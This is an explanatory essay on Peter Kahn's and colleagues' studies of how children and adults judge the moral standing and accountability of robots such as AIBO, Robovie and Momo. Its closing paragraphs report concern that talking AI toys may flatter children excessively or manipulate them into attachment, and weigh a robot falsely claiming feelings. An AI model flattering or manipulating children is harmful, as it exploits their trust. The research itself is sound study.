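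Critics object that the approach assumes universal values. In 2012, Borning himself and Michael Muller urged its proponents to temper their claims about universality. Friedman and Kahn reply that a value can be universal in the abstract while its concrete form varies. People in every culture want some privacy, for example, but they protect it through different customs.

The reply is plausible, though an abstract value gives a designer little guidance. The cookie team needed concrete criteria and drew on American guidelines for research with human subjects. A society that leaves such decisions to families might have chosen different criteria. Borning's group handled this better in UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might grow under different policies. The group openly committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy, and let users choose which other outcomes to compare,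 such as walkable streets or space for business. People who reject those three commitments can at least see what they are.

### What people made of AIBO

In the early 2000s Friedman and Kahn turned to studying AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. It could find and kick a ball, and it learned new behaviour from the way people treated it. Because AIBO had some of the social behaviour of an animal, they could use it to study questions of moral standing as well as agency.

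In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman drew on 6,438 postings in online forums for AIBO enthusiasts. In more than 3,000 of these, members described their relationships with their robots. They spoke of AIBO as a technology in 75% of those postings, as something with mental states in 60% and as a social being in 59%. The categories overlap, and one owner who had bought the robot out of fascination with the technology now cared about him "as a pal". Members granted AIBO moral standing in only 12%, even though the researchers defined the term more broadly than usual, including statements that AIBO could be held responsible or blamed.

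For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues then watched 80 children, aged about three to six, play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of similar size. The children answered questions about both as they played. A random half answered the questions about friendship and moral standing, such as whether it was OK to hit the dog or leave it alone for a week. The answers hardly differed between the two dogs. On average, 63% of answers granted moral standing to AIBO and 67% to the stuffed dog, while 66% granted mental states to AIBO and 64% to the stuffed dog.

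The children behaved very differently toward AIBO and the stuffed dog. They flinched or moved warily away from AIBO 143 times and from the stuffed dog once. They tried to get a response from AIBO, for example by offering it a ball and telling it to kick, 683 times, and from the stuffed dog 180 times. They were rough with the stuffed dog 184 times and with AIBO 39 times. They moved the stuffed dog about and gave it a voice 207 times, and did the same with AIBO 20 times.

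Kahn and his colleagues inferred that the children were not simply playing pretend with AIBO as they did with the stuffed dog. They suggested that such robots may belong to a new category for which English has no good word. Asking whether AIBO is alive would then be like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. The children's behaviour gives this idea only limited support. A child may flinch from any toy that moves suddenly, and has less need to make a dog walk if it walks by itself. There is also reason to doubt that the moral figures reflect what the children believed. They granted moral standing to the stuffed dog in two-thirds of their answers, so many of them may have been pretending, or repeating what adults say about hitting.

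In a 2009 study led by the developmental psychologist Gail Melson, children met AIBO and a living dog, an Australian Shepherd. They granted moral standing to the living dog in 86% of cases and to AIBO in 76%. In 2017, Melson told the World Economic Forum that most children treated AIBO differently from a real dog, but not as an inanimate object or a toy.

In a 2008 study with a therapeutic aim, Cady Stanton, Kahn and colleagues compared how children with autism behaved with AIBO and with a mechanical toy dog that could not respond to them. The children spoke more to AIBO and had more back-and-forth interaction with it. This suggests that a responsive robot can draw out social behaviour, but the researchers did not examine whether the children thought AIBO could be wronged.

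Kahn worried about what children would learn from a pet that needs nothing. "You don't have to feed AIBO," he told the University of Washington in *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), adding that it doesn't care about its owner even if it seems to. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, he called such relationships only "partially moral", because children learn from a real animal's needs that their own wishes don't always come first. He and his colleagues compared caring for AIBO to crying over an old car on its way to the junkyard. They presented the risk to moral development as a supposition, which a single play session can't test.

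### Why 12% and 76% do not conflict

The researchers measured different things in the two studies, so the forum members and the children in Melson's study may disagree less sharply about AIBO's moral standing than they seem to. Nobody asked the forum members whether AIBO could be wronged, so the 12% includes only those who raised the matter themselves. An owner who wrote about batteries might have said yes if asked. The researchers did ask the children directly, and they counted a "not OK" as granting AIBO moral standing.

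Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, pointed out the weakness in this scoring. Two of Melson's five moral questions were about whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. A child could say no because throwing it away would be wasteful, and would say the same of an expensive computer. The 12% is therefore probably too low and the 76% probably too high, and the true figures for adults and children may also differ.

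Kahn's interviewers ask children for their reasons, which would expose such answers. But as with the river, a child who cares about the robot may give only the more obvious reason that concerns people. His group therefore planned to adapt the story of aliens on an Earth without people. They would ask whether the aliens may shut a humanoid robot in a closet for a few years, make it a servant, buy and sell it, or crush it like a used car. No owner would lose money in this story. But its robots live independently of humans, so a child's answer might not apply to a robot that people build and own.

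### Nine benchmarks for humanlike robots

The planned questions about aliens appear in *What is a human?* (2007), which Kahn wrote with Friedman, the Japanese roboticists Hiroshi Ishiguro and Takayuki Kanda, and three others. The group proposed nine psychological benchmarks for measuring progress towards humanlike robots. Each benchmark concerns whether people find a particular basic feature of human life in their dealings with a robot.

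| Benchmark | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether people accept a robot's claim to act independently, for example when a household robot tells its owner to call his mother |
| Imitation | Whether people think a robot copies them actively or by rote, and whether they begin to copy robots |
| Intrinsic moral value | Whether people value a robot for its own sake, apart from its price or usefulness |
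| Moral accountability | Whether people blame a robot itself for unfairness or harm |
| Privacy | Whether people feel that a robot invades their privacy by recording them, even if no other person sees the record |
| Reciprocity | Whether people adjust their wishes to a robot's, or ignore it whenever they like |
| Conventionality | Whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention when someone commits them against a robot |
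| Creativity | Whether people treat a robot as a partner in creative work |
| Authenticity of relation | Whether people relate to a robot as more than a thing they use |

Some of these are much closer to a usable test than others. Nathan Freier, a co-author, had already adapted Turiel's questions for conventionality. Children watched an experimenter play tic-tac-toe with an on-screen software character. The experimenter broke a convention by drawing triangles instead of Xs and Os, and committed a moral violation by calling the character names. The children distinguished the two, as the title of Freier's 2007 report states.

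Kahn and colleagues proposed a test of whether people grant robots intrinsic moral value. It avoids a weakness of the alien story, in which sparing the victims requires no sacrifice from anyone. In the test, a man's robot tells him after a burglary that it is frightened and asks him to stay home every evening for two weeks. The researcher compares his response with what he would do for a human housemate. If he says that robots matter but goes out anyway, he has granted the robot less moral value than his words suggest.

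Kahn and his co-authors separated what a robot is from what people believe about it. A robot might become human without anyone believing it, or people might mistake a machine for a human. The benchmarks measure only belief, so a robot could meet all nine and still lack everything Searle said computers lack. People who held such a robot accountable would be making the mistake that Friedman and Kahn had asked designers in 1992 to prevent.

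## The humanoid robot studies with Hiroshi Ishiguro and Takayuki Kanda

Kahn's later studies used Robovie, a humanoid robot that, unlike AIBO, could speak and object to what people did to it. Hiroshi Ishiguro and Takayuki Kanda developed it at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) in Japan. It has a head, two arms and a wheeled base, and by 2006 it had led groups of schoolchildren around the Osaka Science Museum by itself. During a two-month trial in a Japanese elementary school, many pupils formed something like a friendship with it.

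In their paper on benchmarks, Kahn (2007) and his co-authors gave a practical reason for building such a humanlike machine. People should find it easier to communicate with a robot that looks and acts like a person than to adapt to a computer. Kahn's group in Seattle contributed the interview method. Researchers had often recorded how people behave around robots, but had seldom asked people to explain their thinking and had paid little attention to moral relationships. The partnership lasted until at least 2016, with later papers on whether people would keep a robot's secret and whether a robot could help them be creative.

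The researchers also needed a way for a child to get to know a robot quickly. They used interaction patterns, an idea that Kahn also applies to the ways people engage with nature. In the robot studies, each pattern is a recurring unit of social interaction, such as an introduction, which can be a handshake or a bow. The researchers could arrange several patterns in a plausible order and repeat this short sequence with every participant.

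### The closet experiment

For their 2012 closet paper, Kahn and colleagues brought 90 children into their laboratory, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, in a session built from nine interaction patterns. Hidden operators controlled the robot's speech and movements, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz technique. This gave Robovie abilities that no robot of the time had and kept the session nearly the same for every child. When an interviewer later said that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% of the children said that child was wrong.

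Robovie greeted the child by name and shook hands. It showed the child an aquarium and asked them to point to a coral, then talked about its interest in the sea as they walked. It asked the child to move a ball out of its way. When the experimenter left the room, Robovie stayed silent for a moment, then praised the child's shoes but called them orange, which they were not. It then apologised for seeing colours badly. More than half of the children had not corrected the mistake, and one explained that they hadn't wanted to embarrass him. The child and Robovie then played the guessing game I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

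During the next round, while Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie protested that this wasn't fair, since it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said, "I'm scared of being in the closet," and complained that it would be alone in the dark.

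In a 50-minute interview afterward, 79% of the children said Robovie was intelligent, 60% said it had feelings, and 77% said it could be their friend. While 54% said it was wrong to have put Robovie in the closet, 98% said it would be wrong to do this to a person in a similar situation. None objected to putting a broom in a closet.

These figures count only the children's verdicts. Kahn's group also applied his three-condition test for a moral judgment, and only 31% of the children met all three conditions for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. So the 54% includes children who objected for reasons other than fairness or welfare, or who thought putting a robot in the closet would be fine in a place where everyone does it.

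Some of the drop from 54% to 31% comes from the event itself. Solace Shen, a co-author of the closet paper, pointed this out in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (2015), a doctoral dissertation that Kahn supervised. Shen argued that children apply moral criteria less consistently to unfairness than to physical harm, which may explain why a quarter of them failed the test even for a person. The 31% may therefore be too low. But the drop was steeper for the robot. Of the children who objected to the closet, about 57% passed the full test for Robovie and about 76% for a person.

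Recent independent research suggests that some of the other objectors may have been judging the person mistreating the robot. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants who considered the abuse of a six-legged spider robot argued about property and whether it could feel. With a humanoid robot, they focused on what the act revealed about the abuser's character. Someone who objects only on that ground grants the robot no moral standing. Robovie's shape probably mattered too. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of robots being mistreated and found that a robot's humanlike form determined whether they extended moral consideration to it.

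Few of the children in the closet study thought Robovie should be free: 14% said that a person could not own it, and 11% that a person could not sell it. But when Kahn's group adapted the story of aliens on an Earth without people to robots, 63% said the aliens must not sell Robovie, and 79% objected to crushing it for recycling. These figures are also verdicts, so they should be compared with the 54%, not the 31%. The difference over selling may have little to do with Robovie's liberty, since a child may accept that an owner can sell a robot and still think that aliens should not sell one they merely found.

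### Pretence, and what the script supplied

In a 2008 conference address, the psychologist Herbert Clark proposed an explanation for such results that does not require people to believe robots have minds. He argued that people are used to characters and can be absorbed in a play without mistaking the actor for the king he plays, and that a robot likewise draws them into a pretend space. Severson and Carlson (2010) similarly asked whether children treat a robot as a social being or only as if it were one.

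Kahn and his colleagues gave three replies. The children largely kept to their views for more than an hour, even when interviewers pressed them to explain. Their behaviour, such as hugging Robovie, also matched what they said. In her 2010 dissertation, Rachel Severson had asked children directly whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel. According to "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now", the children's answers revealed pretence about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

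Shen describes Severson's result differently. Children reported no more pretence about the stuffed animal than about Pleo or a real dog, and Severson concluded that the method probably had not drawn out their tendency to pretend. They also credited the stuffed animal with very little, so they may have been answering literally about everything, including Pleo. That gives Kahn's group some support, but because the question never detected pretence, we can't tell whether it would have detected any about Pleo.

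Independent evidence supports the match between children's words and behaviour. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025) found that children reciprocated with a robot much as they did with another child. But children can hug a character they know to be fictional. Behaviour at the closet would have been more telling, but no more than 4% of the children responded aloud to the dispute, not counting remarks they initiated. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult in a laboratory.

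Robovie's lines are a more serious problem than pretence. Kahn's group counted a judgment as moral if the child appealed to fairness or welfare, and Robovie had just appealed to both. The children mentioned fairness in 35% of their justifications about Robovie but only 10% of those about a person, as one would expect if some of them were repeating the robot. The group had no comparison in which Robovie went into the closet without protesting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its protests from that of everything before them.

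The sample was also narrow. All the children came from one Seattle university's participant pool, and 73 of the 86 who gave their race were white. The percentages may not hold in Japan, where Robovie was built and where children had met it in ordinary schools.

### Older children and adults

The 15-year-olds granted Robovie less than the younger children did on almost every question.

| Percentage who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
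|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| it would be wrong for aliens to crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 |

Nearly half of the 15-year-olds, the oldest group, belonged to a cluster of children who granted Robovie almost no moral standing, while the rest scored fairly high. Kahn and his colleagues had not interviewed adults, so they could not tell whether the decline continued into adulthood. They suggested that adolescents might be the most sceptical age group.

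Later evidence makes that unlikely. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children and 156 adults stories in which a boy pushes or insults another boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, children rated the robot's hurt at 2.4, close to the human boy's 2.8. Adults rated it at 0.8, about the same as the toy bear's. In a further experiment with children aged five to ten, older children were more willing to accept mistreatment of a robot. Severson's study of Pleo had shown a similar drop with age, with 52% of ten-year-olds and 12% of adults judging it a moral violation to hit the robot dinosaur.

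Reinecke and her colleagues also tried to rule out pretence by making children give something up to be generous. Children could keep four tokens to exchange for a prize or give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave the robot less than younger children did. But some children gave tokens to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching, so those who gave tokens to the robot may still have been pretending.

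The decline may reflect children learning what robots are, or it may be part of a more general change. Marshall and Wilks (2025) propose that children begin with a wide circle of moral concern that narrows as they grow up. Shen's interviews are some evidence that this narrowing is not the whole explanation, because her older and younger participants differed about a robot but hardly at all about a pet. However, nearly everyone condemned hitting the pet, so a slight narrowing would not have shown. The children's experience with phones, computers and robots did not account for the age difference in her study either. All of these studies compared different people at different ages, and children who grow up with talking robots may keep more of their early views.

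### Robots without hidden operators

Shen studied how children would judge a robot "of the here and now", one that a family could buy. She used RoboMe, a foot-high toy robot with an iPhone for a face, and called it Momo. It ran on its own software and often misunderstood questions. Sixty children, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, talked with it for about eight minutes. Then a visitor asked it "How are you?" five times, got the wrong answer each time, and hit it on the head with a book, after which Momo said it had lost some data.

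By Shen's version of the three-condition test, 93% of the younger children and 43% of the older ones judged the blow a moral violation against Momo. Shen's version also accepted a bare appeal to the robot's emotions, even programmed ones, as a reason. With the traditional list of reasons, the figures were 77% and 30%. Another 60 children met the same character on the iPhone without a body, and only 47% of the younger and 17% of the older ones judged hitting it a moral violation by the wider test. So children can show more moral concern for a fairly crude robot than they did for Robovie, if someone hits it. The children saw the blow to Momo but only imagined the same blow to a person, a pet or a basic phone, which may have raised Momo's figures relative to theirs.

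Children playing freely with real AI toys can look much less considerate. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes sessions at the University of Washington in which eight children aged 6 to 11 tried three plush toys made by Curio that hold conversations using onboard AI models. The children began with friendly questions and were delighted when a toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys often handled harder questions badly, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

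Frustration can't be the whole reason, since Momo failed in much the same way and most of the younger children still defended it. The toy sessions involved a group at play, while Shen's participants watched an adult lose their temper and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. A child who insults a toy may also still think it has feelings. Shen cites interviews with 23 children who had punched, kicked or otherwise abused Robovie in a Japanese shopping mall. About half believed the robot found this stressful or painful.

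### Blaming Robovie for a lost prize

Kahn's group used Robovie to study moral agency as well as moral standing. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each played a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize for finding seven objects in two minutes. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that every student found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree, less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

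The researchers had planned the miscount, and a hidden person was operating the robot, so people were responsible for the loss. The students had no way to know that, but this is still a small example of the misplaced blame that Friedman and Kahn had warned designers about in 1992. The philosopher Markus Kneer has the same worry about more recent findings, and calls people's willingness to blame robots disconcerting because it may shift blame away from the owners, users and designers.

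Many adults will blame a robot, but few think that anyone can wrong one. These attitudes are compatible because, according to a 2007 study by Gray and colleagues, people blame beings that they think can plan and act, and extend protection to beings that they think can feel. The adults in Reinecke's study rated robots' ability to plan and act at 1.8 out of 3, and their ability to feel at only 0.3.

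Kahn and his co-authors applied their findings from the dispute over the lost $20 to war, arguing that military law should take account of robots' moral accountability as well as the chain of command. A dispute over a prize is weak evidence about how people would judge a robot that killed civilians. Kahn's own objection to robotic warfare does not depend on that evidence. He told the university that robotic weapons distance people from war, can numb them to suffering and make war more likely.

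### A new kind of thing, or doubt about the old kinds

Kahn's group also asked the 90 children in the closet study whether Robovie was a living being. 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and his colleagues had already suspected from the AIBO studies that robots might belong to a category of their own. In 2011 they named this idea the new ontological category hypothesis. It holds that a new basic kind of thing is emerging as people build robots with social characteristics, and that people will come to understand these robots as neither living beings nor mere artifacts. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that they took the intermediate blame for the lost prize as a further sign of this new category.

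An "in between" answer can also mean that a child is unsure which familiar category applies. Being unsure whether a virus is alive, for example, doesn't mean that someone has a third category between living and non-living. Intermediate averages are also poor evidence of a new category, because a group's average will fall in the middle if half its members see a robot as a pet and half see it as a phone. The 15-year-olds in the closet study were divided in roughly this way.

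A real category should let people draw conclusions that the old ones do not. Shen found some evidence of this in what she called artificial emotion. Several children argued that Momo's feelings counted morally even though someone had programmed them, and one said that Momo "has feelings like programmed into it" and would still be sad if someone was mean to it. Among the children who met Momo as a robot and judged hitting it a moral violation, 36% of the younger (10 children) and 54% of the older (7 children) gave this kind of reason. Nobody gave it for a person, a pet or a basic phone. The numbers are small, but these children were reasoning about what a programmed feeling is worth, not just hesitating between "alive" and "not alive". On other questions, the old categories fit the children's judgments well. The younger children judged Momo much as they judged a pet, and the older children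 judged it much as they judged a phone, except that more of them objected to hitting Momo.

### Kahn's design dilemma

The closet paper ends with a problem in designing robots for children. Kahn and colleagues imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old boy every day after school and becomes one of his best friends. If it obeys every order, he may learn to treat a friend as a servant. He also misses the give-and-take with other children that Piaget and Kohlberg considered essential to moral development. Designers could instead have the robot push back, as Robovie did, by claiming that it has feelings and deserves fair treatment. But Kahn and his co-authors agree with Searle that present robots lack such qualities and arguably always will, so the robot would be telling the boy something false.

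The case against obedient robots depends on habits formed with a robot carrying over to people. The evidence offered for this is research on violent television and video games, which is only indirect evidence about giving orders to a robot. Other designs are also possible besides the two considered. A robot could insist on taking turns, or stop playing when a child shouts, without saying that it is afraid of the dark. Children might still believe that such a robot has feelings, even if it never claimed to. Momo complained of lost data and never of hurt feelings, yet most of the younger children who defended it appealed to its emotions.

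Kahn and his colleagues admit they have no easy answer. They suggest that people keep speaking about the deepest human experiences, such as love, music and sleeping under the night sky, and hold technologists to that standard. Their suggestion is a reminder of what a child could lose, but a designer can't use it to decide how the robot should respond to the boy's next order.

Speaking to the University of Washington about the closet study, Kahn warned that "corporations will go with the design that makes the most money", whether or not it is best for children. He feared that robot nannies could stunt children's emotional and intellectual growth. Talking toys are now on sale, and Aayushi Dangol, a lead author of the research on Curio's toys, told UW News that such toys may flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment.
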